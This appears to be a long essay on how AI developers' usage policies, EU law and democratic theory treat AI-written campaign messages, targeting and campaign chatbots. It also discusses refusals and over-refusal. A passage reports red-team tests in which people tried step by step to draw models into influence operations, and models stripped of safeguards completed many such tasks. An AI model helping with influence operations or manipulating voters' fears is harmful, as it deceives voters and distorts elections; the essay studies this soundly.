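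The rule on data is similarly narrow. A campaign may ask ChatGPT to summarise a test in which a leaflet moved renters by 8 points, but not to decide which renters should get the leaflet. A staff member can read the summary and make the list in a spreadsheet. The rule is a small inconvenience for a campaign with four leaflets, but it prevents a campaign from writing a different letter for every voter, because no staff could make so many choices by hand. The personality-fitted messages would also run into OpenAI's separate limits on using its tools to profile people by their personal traits or to infer sensitive facts about them.

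Some cases remain unclear. OpenAI's help page *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lets campaigns use its tools for translation and "everyday writing" but forbids adapting a mass message for one group of voters. Translating a finished leaflet into Spanish falls under both rules.

OpenAI says the restrictions are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. The election post similarly describes norms for political AI as still developing. This is a reason to wait, but it doesn't imply that a truthful, segmented letter is wrong. It also doesn't specify what would count as having adapted. OpenAI's usage policies already barred campaigns in March 2023 from generating material in high volumes, tailoring it to particular demographic groups or building campaign chatbots, so the wait has lasted more than three years and through two major election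 years.

OpenAI hints at a second reason on the help page, where it says it hopes AI will take over office work and free campaign staff to spend more time in communities, listening to voters. Farrell and Han, who worry that microtargeting collects votes without building lasting organisations, would presumably share this hope. A ban on automated outreach gives a campaign some reason to spend the saved hours with voters, though it could just as well spend them on television.

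OpenAI also sells advertising space in ChatGPT and keeps politics out of it more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, prohibits ads for or against political actors, elections, public policy or contested social issues. It also prohibits government public service announcements and ads that encourage people to vote. The company won't place ordinary ads beside conversations about political advocacy or campaigning either. OpenAI presented the ban on political ads as a decision for "this cycle", so the ban may change.

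The advertising ban covers public policy in general, but the definition of political campaigning covers only candidates, parties and ballot measures. A chatbot that argued for a higher minimum wage, as some did in the persuasion experiments, would fall outside that definition unless wages were on the ballot. OpenAI's separate ban on lobbying might still apply. The gap is odd because conversations moved opinion much further on policies than on presidential candidates.

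### Anthropic: from no campaigning to no deception

Anthropic started with stricter rules. An early policy barred businesses from political advocacy and from "targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums". Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June that year, barred every user from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" and from asking for votes or donations. In *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), the company presented this as a clearer statement of a ban it had always had.

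All five of the mayoral candidate's requests broke the 2024 rule, including the one for the public speech. Read literally, the rule also barred a resident from getting help with a letter to the newspaper supporting a new bus route, since the letter would promote a position on an issue.

The company gave up the broad ban a year later. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the ban had seemed appropriate while the risks of AI-generated content to democracy were unknown, but that users had found it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, Anthropic prohibited only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that targeted voters. The new clause forbade "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", and another forbade systematic vote solicitation that could undermine the integrity of an election.

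Claude could now write the candidate's speech. It could probably write the published versions too, since a page that anyone can open doesn't depend on data about individuals. The targeting clause described letters like David Kloiber's, which was built from the voter file and web searches about the recipient.

Anthropic announced the next change on 8 October 2026. The new policy took effect on 12 November, according to a note by the law firm Marks & Clerk, *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). ConductAtlas, which archives such documents, recorded the same date as printed on the policy itself. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* no longer contains the clauses on personalised targeting and systematic vote solicitation.

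Anthropic's election changes loosened its rules on targeting, although Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) described them as a tightening ahead of the midterms. The new policy took effect nine days after Americans voted on 3 November, so the old ban on targeting still applied on election day.

Engadget reports that the ban was dropped because it could have blocked harmless work such as translating voter guides or sending ballot cure notices, which tell voters about a mistake in their ballot, such as a missing signature, in time to correct it. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026) gives a similar example, preparing voter information in different languages.

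These examples show that the rule was badly drafted, but they don't explain why Anthropic removed it instead of narrowing it. A ballot cure notice uses personal data to help somebody vote without telling her whom to vote for. OpenAI's definition of campaigning covers only advocacy, so it excludes such notices. Anthropic could have narrowed its ban to personalised appeals for votes. Perhaps it had other reasons, or thought its remaining rules covered the harms of targeting.

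### What the remaining clauses reach

The election section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now forbids false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies or voting. It also forbids impersonating candidates and officials, using deception or intimidation to discourage people from voting, and interfering with the vote count. Users may not send automated messages to voters at scale while concealing that a machine produced them. A neighbouring section covers campaigns that hide their sponsor or use fake accounts to exaggerate how many people hold a view. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that this section covers deceptive activity "of any kind (whether political or commercial)".

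The private versions of the candidate's programme contain no false statement, and Anthropic doesn't say whether leaving out the levy makes them misleading. Almost every campaign leaflet leaves something out, so a company that treated omission as deception would again forbid most campaign writing. A workable middle course would be to object when a campaign gives different groups incompatible impressions of the same programme, which the private versions come close to doing.

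Kloiber's letters didn't mention AI. Whether Claude could have written them depends on what counts as concealing a message's artificial origin. If silence counts, the letters would have needed a disclosure. They would be allowed without one if concealment requires active pretence, such as claiming that the candidate personally wrote to each voter. A first-person letter with a candidate's name at the bottom falls somewhere between silence and active pretence.

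Several clauses bear on the personality-fitted messages, though none was written with campaigns in mind. Anthropic forbids techniques "used to infer emotions of a natural person", except for medical or safety reasons. The campaign wants the system to infer what each voter fears, and fear is an emotion, although a lasting tendency to worry is usually called a personality trait. Anthropic also forbids scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without their knowledge or consent, but a support score isn't obviously a measure of either. The ban on inferring political opinions applies only to biometric data such as faces, so it doesn't cover a guess based on magazine subscriptions.

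Business Today reports that the misuse of personal data remains prohibited. The clause on building profiles covers only those that draw on several sources, that someone compiles for sale, licensing or disclosure to third parties without the profiled person's agreement, and that further a use the policy already prohibits. It therefore doesn't cover a campaign that builds profiles for its own use. It could cover a data vendor that sells them, but only if they further a prohibited use such as deception, because targeting itself is no longer prohibited.

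The clause most relevant to persuasion forbids products or services that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". The 2024 policy used nearly the same words. This wording resembles the view that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reason, and it is just as hard to apply to the letter about the anxious renter's lease. To tell whether the letter impaired her decision-making, Anthropic would need to know how real the risk was, and probably what effect other wordings had.

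The chatbot is a much simpler case. Anthropic requires every public chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface, and the candidate's chatbot does so. The policy doesn't stop it from then arguing for her for as long as the voter likes, provided its claims aren't false or misleading.

Anthropic also doesn't require anyone to check campaign messages before they go out. It does require a qualified person to review AI recommendations in eleven areas it considers high-risk, such as medicine, credit and housing, but voting isn't one of them. The renter's landlord would therefore need a person to review Claude's ranking of her rental application, while the candidate wouldn't need anyone to review a letter telling her that she might lose her home.

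### The five requests under four policies

Neither company has ruled on cases like these, so the entries below are interpretations of their written policies. The September 2025 column is based on the old targeting clause.

| Request | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public speech | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
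| Published versions | Forbidden as segmented messages | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Private versions | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if the campaign uses data to pick recipients | Allowed, unless the omissions count as misleading |
| Personality-fitted messages | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Doubtful, because of the clauses on emotions and manipulation |
| Chatbot | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear, because of the clause on vote solicitation | Allowed if it discloses that it is an AI |

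Neither company claims to apply a theory of democracy, so matching their rules to one is a matter of interpretation. Anthropic's current rules seem to fit a competitive theory that requires a fair contest. They protect the vote count, access to the polls and the truth about what candidates propose, and otherwise leave rivals free to persuade. They are stricter than Schumpeter's definition of democracy, which included even fraudulent competition, and closer to Shapiro, who wants parties to compete over policies that voters know about. A deliberative democrat would welcome the manipulation clause and the disclosure rule, but would find no rule requiring the campaign to show the shopkeepers what it had told the parents.

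The September 2025 rule comes closest to the deliberative verdicts. It allowed the speech and, on the most natural reading, the published versions, but prohibited the letters that depended on private data. The match is partly accidental, because Anthropic said it aimed to stop what was "misleading or invasive", and invasiveness is a privacy concern. A letter to renters that set out all three policies would satisfy a deliberative democrat but could still have broken the rule. The abortion-rights mailing in Oregon could also have broken it, because the group used survey answers to choose recipients.

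OpenAI's rule is harder to match to either theory. It keeps an answerable person between the AI system and the voter, which deliberative democrats value, but it also forbids the published versions, which they accept, and the chatbot, which they accept on conditions. A competitive democrat would see the rule as a restriction on campaigning, though one that applies equally to every candidate. OpenAI gives the best explanation, which is that it is being cautious about volume while other people decide what they think. Anthropic's 2024 ban applied the same caution more completely.

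### Whether the models follow the rules

Companies can enforce a usage policy by training the model to decline forbidden requests or by watching for customers who break the rules. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude declines such requests. The company gave its models 600 election-related prompts, half of them harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half legitimate. The legitimate prompts included requests to create campaign content, so refusing to write an ordinary leaflet would have lowered a model's score. The 2024 policy had prohibited writing such leaflets.

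Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to every prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them. The rates were lower, 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet, in longer simulated conversations where someone tried step by step to get help with an influence operation (a coordinated effort to manipulate opinion with fake personas or fabricated content).

These results are of limited use for judging how models handle campaign requests. Anthropic wrote the rules, sorted the prompts into harmful and legitimate, and assessed the answers. Its ban on targeting voters was in force at the time, in April 2026, but its description of the test gives misinformation as the only example of a harmful request. A model could score well by refusing to write obvious lies and still write a letter based on somebody's voter file.

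Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and carry out a multi-step influence operation without a person prompting them. With their safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without those safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. At least in those two models, the refusals therefore came more from training and safeguards than from a lack of ability.

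In its election post, OpenAI describes its detection systems, investigators and regular reports on misuse. It gives no figures for how often ChatGPT declines to write campaign messages at scale or how many campaigns have lost their accounts for generating them.

The closest thing to an outside test of these rules is an experiment with another purpose, in which Chen and colleagues found that models from four companies, including Google and xAI, almost never refused to argue their assigned side. This suggests that the models will readily do this kind of work when asked, and that a ban on campaign chatbots therefore depends mostly on the company noticing who is running one. It doesn't prove that any model broke its developer's rules, since the conversations were research and concerned policies instead of candidates.

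A model cannot easily apply OpenAI's rule by itself, because a single request looks the same whether it is one of a kind or one of thousands. Someone who asks for a friendly letter to a neighbour about the mayoral election may want one letter or may be making the first of 50,000 identical requests. The company has to look at the account's activity, where thousands of similar requests in an afternoon are easy to see. A small campaign that makes forty versions of a leaflet over a month would be much harder to distinguish from an enthusiastic volunteer.

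Anthropic's rule against misleading voters has the opposite weakness. A model can sometimes detect a false statement while writing, because the statement can appear in a single letter. But if the campaign asks a model to write to shopkeepers about lower rates, the model has no information about the candidate's planned levy unless somebody gives it the whole programme. Anthropic could connect the three letters only if it could link the accounts the campaign used to write them.

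Companies catch some operations after the fact. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* describes a case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, in which a French advertising agency ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local news outlets. The network used Claude to write articles in a standard format and published at least 8,913 of them in around 20 languages, though most had few readers. Anthropic removed the account and banned the organisation. The fake outlets made this a clear violation. Investigators would find it much harder to notice an honest campaign that sends too many emails.

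Usage policies of this kind don't apply to a campaign that runs an openly available model on its own computer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that even a model small enough to run on a laptop can be persuasive. Strict rules at one company may therefore lead a determined campaign to switch suppliers or run a model itself. They still make AI persuasion harder for everyone else, since most local candidates don't have the skill or time to set up their own system.

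### What the law regulates instead

OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, an American bill that is narrower than OpenAI's own rule. According to OpenAI, the bill would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. It wouldn't affect any of the mayoral candidate's requests, because she is running for a city office and her messages are true. The bill's focus on deception makes it closer to Anthropic's current policy. A company can set stricter rules for its customers than it would want Congress to set for everyone.

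The European Union has gone further by regulating political advertising regardless of who or what wrote it. Most of Regulation 2024/900, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, has applied since 10 October 2025. It covers ads that a campaign pays others to spread as well as those its own staff produce. Each ad needs a label identifying it as political and naming the sponsor, and a notice stating who paid, how much, which election the ad concerns and whether it was targeted.

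The regulation also restricts the use of personal data to choose who sees an online political ad. The data must come from the voter, who must have explicitly agreed to this use. Even then, the sponsor may not use especially sensitive data, such as religion, health, ethnic origin or political opinions, to profile people. Parties may still write to their own members and subscribers using the details those people gave them. A support score estimates a person's political opinions, so much of the targeting that Nickerson and Rogers describe as routine in America would be unlawful online in the EU.

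The rules wouldn't affect the mayoral candidate's speech and would barely affect the published versions, since she uses nobody's data to decide who reads them. She could send the private versions as online ads only to people who had agreed to it, and the notice would reveal that she had targeted them but not mention the levy. The personality-fitted messages would need the same consent, and few people are likely to agree to let a campaign study their fears. But the limits on targeting apply only to online advertising. If she sent her letters by post, as Kloiber did, she would still have to label them and obey general data protection law.

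Like Anthropic's 2025 policy, the regulation treats targeting by personal data as a problem even when the message is true. But the EU lets voters waive the protection, and Anthropic does not. The regulation also doesn't limit how many different messages a campaign may send to people who have consented.

Google and Meta, two of the largest advertising companies, chose to stop selling political ads in the EU rather than carry them under these conditions. Google announced its decision in November 2024, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, followed in July 2025. Both complained of legal uncertainty and withdrew around the time the rules took effect. Legislators had set conditions for targeted advertising, but the companies responded by ending all paid political advertising on their platforms in the EU.

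This removes many opportunities to target voters, including those that help small parties. Campaigns may put more effort into unpaid posts, letters, text messages and chatbots. If they do, rivals and journalists will see less, because the platforms' public archives covered only the ads they sold.

The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or the way people vote. The category excludes tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as software for organising a campaign's logistics. OpenAI draws a similar line, allowing internal briefings and planning but forbidding automated outreach. The Act, by contrast, allows high-risk systems but requires their providers to assess and reduce the risks, document how the systems work, keep records and make sure that people can oversee them.

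The candidate's chatbot would clearly belong in this category, and a service that wrote letters to voters very probably would too. A general-purpose model such as ChatGPT isn't intended to influence votes, so the duties would fall mainly on a vendor that built a campaign product on it. Deliberative democrats might find the records the most useful part, but the Act requires providers to keep them only for regulators and the system's operators. It doesn't require providers to publish conversations so that the candidate's opponent can answer them.

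The AI Act also bans manipulative techniques, in words much like Anthropic's. It prohibits subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A campaign could argue that voting for the wrong mayoral candidate does the voter no significant harm. Anthropic's clause gives no obvious basis for that argument.

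The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They will begin after the French presidential election of April 2027 but before the European Parliament election of 2029.

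## What an AI should do when the two theories disagree

Until those duties begin, and in places without such a law, a developer's own policy largely determines what the mayoral candidate can get from a commercial AI system. A developer could try to base its policy on democratic theory, but competitive and deliberative democrats clearly agree about only two of her five requests. Both accept the public speech and the published versions, but they disagree about the private versions, the personality-fitted messages and, to a lesser extent, the chatbot. The developer could adopt any of four rules.

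- Equal service: the system writes for every lawful campaign on the same terms.
- The deliberative test: the system refuses any request that fails deliberative standards.
- The shared minimum: the system refuses only what defenders of both theories reject, such as lies about facts or identity and attempts to keep people from voting.
- Conditional service: the system writes targeted messages if the campaign publishes them, links each one to the whole programme and discloses the use of AI.

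| Rule | Private versions | Personality-fitted messages | Chatbot | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal service | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Voters, and rivals with less data |
| Deliberative test | Refused | Refused | Allowed only if it explains the whole programme and the candidate answers for it | Campaigns with few staff |
| Shared minimum | Allowed, unless omission counts as deceit | Allowed if the claims are true | Allowed if it says it is an AI | Voters misled by true statements |
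| Conditional service | Allowed once public and linked | Allowed on paper, but hardly workable | Allowed with disclosure and published conversations | Campaigns that rely on secrecy, and the developer |

Equal service is the easiest rule for a developer to follow, since the developer keeps every customer and leaves the hard questions to lawmakers. Under this rule, the shopkeeper has to find out about the levy for himself or pay it for four years. Under the deliberative test, the campaign is worse off instead, and so are voters who would have liked to question a chatbot. The model would also have to judge whether each message gives its reader a good enough reason, and campaigns would struggle to predict its decisions.

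Under conditional service, when the candidate asks for a letter to shopkeepers, the system first asks for her whole programme, so it learns about the levy. It then writes a letter that leads with business rates and links to the rest of the programme, and the campaign puts a copy in a public archive. The campaign could delete the link or forget to archive the letter, so the developer would have to check on the campaign or run the archive itself.

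These conditions don't work well for the personality-fitted messages. The anxious renter couldn't learn from a published copy or an AI label why her letter dwelt on eviction, and few campaigns would want to print the reason. Publication could also harm her, because neighbours might recognise her from a letter about her lease even without her name on it.

Mráz (2023), in *A Polarization-Containing Ethics of Campaign Advertising*, doubts that openness is enough even for ordinary targeting. He argues that companies that carry political ads should refuse to target them online at all. People at a rally in a poor rural district can guess that the speech was meant for them, and can compare it with what the candidate said in the capital. Online, a voter would have to study the targeting criteria of every ad and find out what everybody else received, which is reasonable to expect only of someone who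 could do it full time.

He is right about voters, but the people most likely to use an archive are opponents and journalists. A rival could use an AI system to sort 50,000 letters in an afternoon and then tell the shopkeepers about the levy. In the five-voter example, the candidate lost the majority as soon as one voter in it learned the rest of the programme. Conditional service therefore depends on somebody having the time and motive to read the archive, and a small city with one struggling newspaper may not have anyone who does.

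### Why the shared minimum is not halfway

A rule that refuses only what both theories reject sounds like a fair compromise. Let $C$ be the set of requests that competitive democrats reject and $D$ the set that deliberative democrats reject. The shared minimum refuses $C \cap D$, the requests in both sets. But deliberative democrats reject nearly everything that competitive democrats reject, and a good deal more. $C$ therefore lies almost entirely inside $D$, and

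$$C \cap D \approx C.$$

An AI that refuses only what both theories reject will therefore refuse nearly the same requests as one that follows competitive theory alone. Refusing whatever either theory rejects would likewise be nearly the same as applying the deliberative test. Competitive theory permits all five of the candidate's requests, and so does the shared minimum, unless the developer treats omitting the levy as deceit.

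Anthropic's current policy is close to this rule, though its clauses on manipulation and on inferring emotions go further. A developer that chooses the shared minimum has mostly sided with competitive democracy. That may be the right side, but the developer should defend it as a side, not as a midpoint between the two theories. The developer has also sided with Shapiro's version of competitive democracy over Schumpeter's, because only Shapiro's implies a ban on lying.

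A better argument for the shared minimum is that people can enforce it. In *The Ethics of Electioneering*, Beerbohm (2016) holds candidates to a much higher standard. According to Bagg and Tranvik's summary in *An Adversarial Ethics of Campaigns and Elections*, he argues that candidates ask voters for trust whenever they make a promise or a factual claim, and so have a duty to avoid lying, bullshitting, pandering, mudslinging and strategic ambiguity.

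Bagg and Tranvik think that only the ban on lying could plausibly work. Nobody referees campaign speech, so the parties' own supporters have to punish violations, and a voter who punishes her candidate may help elect someone she considers worse. She and her opponents would also have to agree that a violation had occurred. They can sometimes agree about a blatant lie, but they will disagree about whether a candidate is pandering to voters or listening to them.

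A developer can enforce more than partisans can, because it loses a customer, not an election, when it declines a request. But ambiguous rules are still a problem. A model that refused to pander would have to tell pandering from listening thousands of times a day, and every mistake would look political. It is much easier to check whether a letter contains a link or whether a campaign has filed its copies. If a good rule has to be enforceable, conditional service does about as well as the shared minimum.

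### Neither refusing nor serving everyone is neutral

A developer may refuse all campaign work and say it is staying out of politics, or serve every campaign and say it takes no side. Either policy can be neutral in the sense that it treats all campaigns alike, but both change the campaigns' chances of winning.

When an AI refuses to write campaign messages, it does the most damage to the campaign with the worst alternative. If a personal letter takes ten minutes to write, 50,000 of them would take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for four people. A well-funded candidate can hire writers or, more sensibly, an engineer to run an openly available model. A candidate who has only her husband and a laptop probably can't. This disadvantage matters more for emails and chatbots, which cost little to deliver, than for posted letters, which at David Kloiber's prices would also cost her about $100,000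 to mail.

Refusal can also hurt honest campaigns more than dishonest ones. OpenAI tells campaigns to ask themselves whether they are building a process that creates or adapts messages at scale. A campaign that answers honestly gives up the tool, while a less scrupulous one keeps using it until somebody notices. Bagg and Tranvik criticise "abstinence-only" ethics for this reason. If one cyclist starts doping and nobody stops him, the others have to follow or lose, even if they disapprove. They think a business that gives up a profitable but harmful practice should also try to make it unprofitable for everyone else, by agreement with its competitors or by lobbying for a law.

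Giving every campaign the same AI help favours those with more resources. The same model will write better-targeted letters for a campaign with a complete voter file and tested messages than for one with only a street map, and the richer campaign can also send more of them.

Lawyers raise a similar problem in court. *Undercutting Justice* (Agmon, 2020) observes that people in modern adversarial systems normally can't make their case effectively without a professional, and argues in its subtitle that the market should not allocate legal representation. In one respect, a widely available AI system is fairer than the market for lawyers, because it can give every campaign the same advocate. But developers may charge more for their best models, and a system may serve one side less well, as happened when chatbots made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates. A developer that promises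 equal service should therefore test whether its system's work is equally good for each side.

As a partial remedy, Mráz suggests that companies that sell advertising space should make room for less established voices with fewer resources, though not necessarily for free or without limit. A developer could similarly offer small campaigns cheap access and some technical help. It would then have to decide which campaigns count as small, which could be difficult because a new party with few members may be funded by a billionaire.

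There is no agreed baseline for measuring whether a rule changed a candidate's chances. The race could be compared with an election in which nobody has AI, or one in which each campaign uses whatever it can build or buy. A developer can at least apply its rule equally and publish how often it refuses each side. Exceptions need particular care. Anthropic's policy, for example, lets the company agree on different restrictions with certain government customers to suit their public mission. The clause isn't about campaigning, but it could give a mayor seeking re-election an advantage over a challenger who has no city government behind her.

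### The defence that advocates give

Lawyers argue for clients whose conduct they may disapprove of, and speechwriters write speeches for policies they would vote against. A developer could argue that its system should be allowed to do the same. If the comparison holds, the system could write even the frightening letters, and only the candidate would be to blame.

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) examines such defences in law, business and politics. One of his examples is a campaign strategist who distorts an opponent's record to deceive voters. He sets out her possible excuses as pairs of claims that are easy to confuse. Somebody else may deceive the voters if she doesn't, but that doesn't mean somebody else would do it more viciously. Perhaps she should set aside her own interests when she serves a candidate, but that doesn't mean she should set aside her moral judgement. Applbaum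 thinks the first claim in each pair may be true but justifies little, while the second would justify a lot but is false.

He also imagines a country called Roland, where nobody pursues their own advantage. Instead, each citizen appoints a trustee to pursue it for them and acts as trustee for somebody else. The people of Roland sell worthless paintings and lobby for the right to dump poison, just as selfish people would. They pride themselves on their loyalty to their clients, but the people who drink the poisoned water are harmed just as much as if the lobbyists had been working for themselves.

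Applbaum concludes that a role can't ordinarily make an action permissible if it would be wrong without the role. Most campaign writing needs no professional excuse, because anybody may write a truthful speech for a candidate, but the personality-fitted letter does. If a volunteer shouldn't play on an anxious neighbour's fears to win her vote, she still shouldn't when the campaign pays her, and neither should a company that sells the same service.

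A role can still make a difference when the listener knows about it. A voter who knows that a chatbot works for the candidate can allow for its bias, much as a juror does with a lawyer. This helps to excuse one-sided argument. But a shopkeeper can't allow for a levy he has never heard of, and Applbaum points out that expecting deception doesn't amount to consenting to it.

Courts also have safeguards around advocacy that campaigns lack. *Ethics for Adversaries and Political Deliberation* (Toscano 2013) uses the legal philosopher David Luban's definition of the adversary system, which consists of an impartial tribunal, formal rules, and parties who present their own cases and challenge each other's. In court, lawyers argue and someone else decides, whereas in a parliament, as Jeremy Bentham noted, each member argues as an advocate and then votes as a judge. Elections are more like courts in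 this respect, because voters choose between the advocates. But no judge keeps misleading evidence from voters, and a campaign that sends private letters in effect presents a different case to each of them. The comparison with lawyers therefore works best for public speeches, which need little defense anyway.

The lawyer's licence rests on the idea that one-sided efforts add up to a good result. Applbaum separates three versions of this idea. In the strongest, everyone does better when each person is partisan than when each tries to consider everything. In a more modest version, it is best for everybody to be partisan once some people are. In the weakest, institutions neutralise the damage that partisanship does.

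Competitive democrats need only the weakest version, but they still have to explain how it works. For elections, their explanation is that rivals answer each other, but rivals can't answer letters they never see. Applbaum adds that even where the explanation holds, it may be wrong for a person to do something that it isn't wrong for a society to allow. So even if competitive democrats show that the law should permit frightening letters, they haven't shown that a developer may write them.

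### One writer for every side

Applbaum's longest example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Louis XVI appointed him, and he kept his post through the Revolution, executing members of each defeated faction in turn with professional detachment. An AI system can work for two opposing campaigns on the same afternoon. A court wouldn't normally let one lawyer represent both sides, because each client needs a loyal lawyer who keeps her secrets. An AI developer can keep one campaign's plans out of the other's letters, but it may still hold both campaigns' drafts.

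An AI that serves every side also lacks an excuse that human campaigners have. Bagg and Tranvik observe that an election may matter too much for a decent candidate to withdraw just because dishonest tactics give an advantage. If nobody can stop her opponents from using such tactics, they think she may be excused for some deception herself. The importance of the right candidate winning can't excuse deception by a system that writes for both, since it helps the wrong one just as much. The system's developer is more like the business owners in their argument, who compete mainly for money. Bagg and Tranvik would expect those owners to leave the business if they couldn't stop a destructive practice.

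Civil servants may be a closer comparison than lawyers, because they serve whichever party is in office. British civil servants often say their role requires them to filter out their own moral objections. Applbaum thinks instead that public servants have to judge whether a policy is just and legitimate, and that their judgement will sometimes justify disobedience. But when one official refuses, her colleagues can still decide for themselves, whereas a model used by thousands of campaigns would refuse all of them in the same way, even when refusing was a mistake. That is a reason for its developer to keep refusals few and predictable, and to base them on a published rule instead of the model's assessment of a particular policy.

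The comparison with speechwriters fits well except when a promise has to be kept. Mráz describes Beerbohm's view that candidates become accountable by making promises and vouching for what they say. An AI system can draft a promise to lower business rates, but only the candidate can make it. Mráz adds that voters can hold her to account together only if at least some of her promises are consistent and addressed to all voters. Renters, shopkeepers and parents who received separate letters could each complain about a broken promise, but they would have no shared statement of what they had elected her to do. A link in each letter to her whole programme would provide one.

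### Who may make the rule

A printer can turn down a political leaflet, and few people would object if a small software company refused similar work. There is more reason to object when a company supplies many of a country's campaigns, because its choices have a greater effect on what voters receive and nobody elected it. Mráz considers this objection in the case of social media companies, which could turn economic power into political power by favouring the candidates they prefer.

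He answers that companies should apply specific criteria, and that the public may criticise them for abusing their position. His main example is hateful advertising, which he defines as ads that present legitimate opponents or whole social groups as having no proper place in the political community. If people broadly agree on what counts as hateful, a company that refuses such ads is unlikely to look partisan. If they don't, or if a few companies dominate the market, he wants an independent body such as an electoral commission to decide contested cases. Companies would still have to watch for these cases and refer them to that body.

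On this reasoning, a developer can refuse lies and impersonation on its own authority, because nearly everybody condemns them. There is no such agreement about targeting. OpenAI forbids a good deal that Anthropic allows, and democratic theorists disagree as well. Mráz nevertheless wants companies to refuse online targeted ads without waiting for a commission. This is hard to reconcile with his own test, since people disagree about whether targeting should be banned.

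His argument also applies less directly to AI developers than to the companies that carry ads. Those companies handle a message last before it reaches voters, so they have the final chance to stop a harmful one. They also have no constituents to represent, and they profit from the contest, so it is fair to ask them to help protect it. A developer may profit too, but when its system drafts a campaign letter, a staff member will still edit it and a printer will print it. A system running a chatbot reaches voters much more directly, so the case for the developer to set conditions is stronger for the chatbot than for the letter.

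Legislators have a mandate that developers lack, and their rules can bind campaigns that run open models on their own computers. But legislators also stand in the elections they regulate. Bagg and Tranvik warn that a regulator who could silence or disqualify candidates for what they say would endanger the open society that elections are supposed to protect. A law on publication and labelling carries less of this risk, because an official would need to check only whether the campaign had filed its letters and could leave the public to decide whether they were fair.

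Rival candidates can also make rules for themselves. Bagg and Tranvik mention nine candidates for mayor of New York City in 1989 who set up a nonpartisan committee to discourage appeals to racial and ethnic division. The political theorist William Galston thought the committee was at least somewhat effective. An AI developer could offer to apply any conditions that all the candidates in a race accept. Such an agreement would have more authority than a company's policy, but well-known candidates might settle on terms that kept newcomers unknown.

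Public consultation would help a developer learn what voters object to. The developer could ask a cross-section of a city's residents whether they would mind a campaign letter tailored to their job, or one tailored to their temperament. The answers would be especially useful to OpenAI, which is waiting for the public to adapt. But a panel that a company chose and paid would have no authority over the candidates, and the company could ignore its answers.

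While the two theories disagree, a developer still needs a rule, since doing whatever customers ask is also a rule. It can publish the rule before the campaign begins and keep it unchanged until the election is over. When it refuses a campaign's request, it can say which condition the request failed to meet and let someone outside the company hear any complaint.

### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

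Philosophers call doubt about which values are correct moral uncertainty. One way to handle it is to weigh the theories by how likely they seem. Let $p$ be the probability that the deliberative theory is right, $h$ the harm that the private letters do if it is, and $g$ the good they do if the competitive theory is right instead. The system should then write the letters if

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,h.$$

Suppose that $p$ is 0.4, $h$ is 10 and $g$ is 2. The left side is 1.2 and the right side is 4, so the system should refuse. But $h$ measures damage to public reasoning and $g$ measures a benefit to competition, and neither theory provides a way to convert one into the other. If someone also valued the benefit at 10, the left side would be 6 and the system should write the letters. The result depends mostly on the judgement used to choose the numbers.

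Refusing the disputed requests is not always safe, because refusal can tilt the contest. It is consistent with both theories, because competitive democrats permit these requests but don't oblige anyone to carry them out. But if a system refused whatever any theory prohibits, it would always have to follow the strictest one. If some third theory prohibited all rhetoric, the system would have to refuse the public speech too.

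The developer can often do better by changing the request than by choosing between the theories. If the candidate publishes her letters to each group and links them to the whole programme, the main deliberative objection disappears. Competitive democrats lose little, and those who agree with Shapiro gain, because rivals can see what to attack. The candidate loses only secrecy, but a strict follower of Schumpeter could object that his theory never required her to give it up, so helping her only on this condition isn't neutral either.

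No similar change would make the personality-fitted messages acceptable. Without the appeal to the renter's anxiety, the letter is an ordinary one about apartments, which the candidate could have requested instead. Competitive democrats merely tolerate these messages, and fitting a message to a person seems to add little persuasion, so refusing them to every campaign gives up little that either theory values.

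Whether an AI should help with the chatbot depends mostly on how the campaign runs it. A chatbot that answers questions about the whole programme has some value under both theories, provided the campaign publishes the conversations with names removed and stands by the answers. If the AI refused to help, voters would lose that benefit.

Some deliberative democrats don't want their standards applied in full to campaigns, which is another reason to prefer conditions over the deliberative test. Mráz reports that Dennis Thompson, who wrote with Gutmann about mutually acceptable reasons, does not expect campaigns to serve any deliberative function (*The Political Ethics of Political Campaigns*, 2019).

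Some of the uncertainty is about morality in general rather than democracy. Applbaum says that if morality is a matter of adding up benefits and burdens, there is no deep objection to an adversarial institution whose benefits offset its burdens. But he believes that people who bear a burden are owed a reason they could reasonably accept. A shopkeeper might accept that the letter led with the part he would like, since the rest was one click away. He would find it harder to accept the parents' and renters' satisfaction with the result as a reason for his never hearing about the levy.

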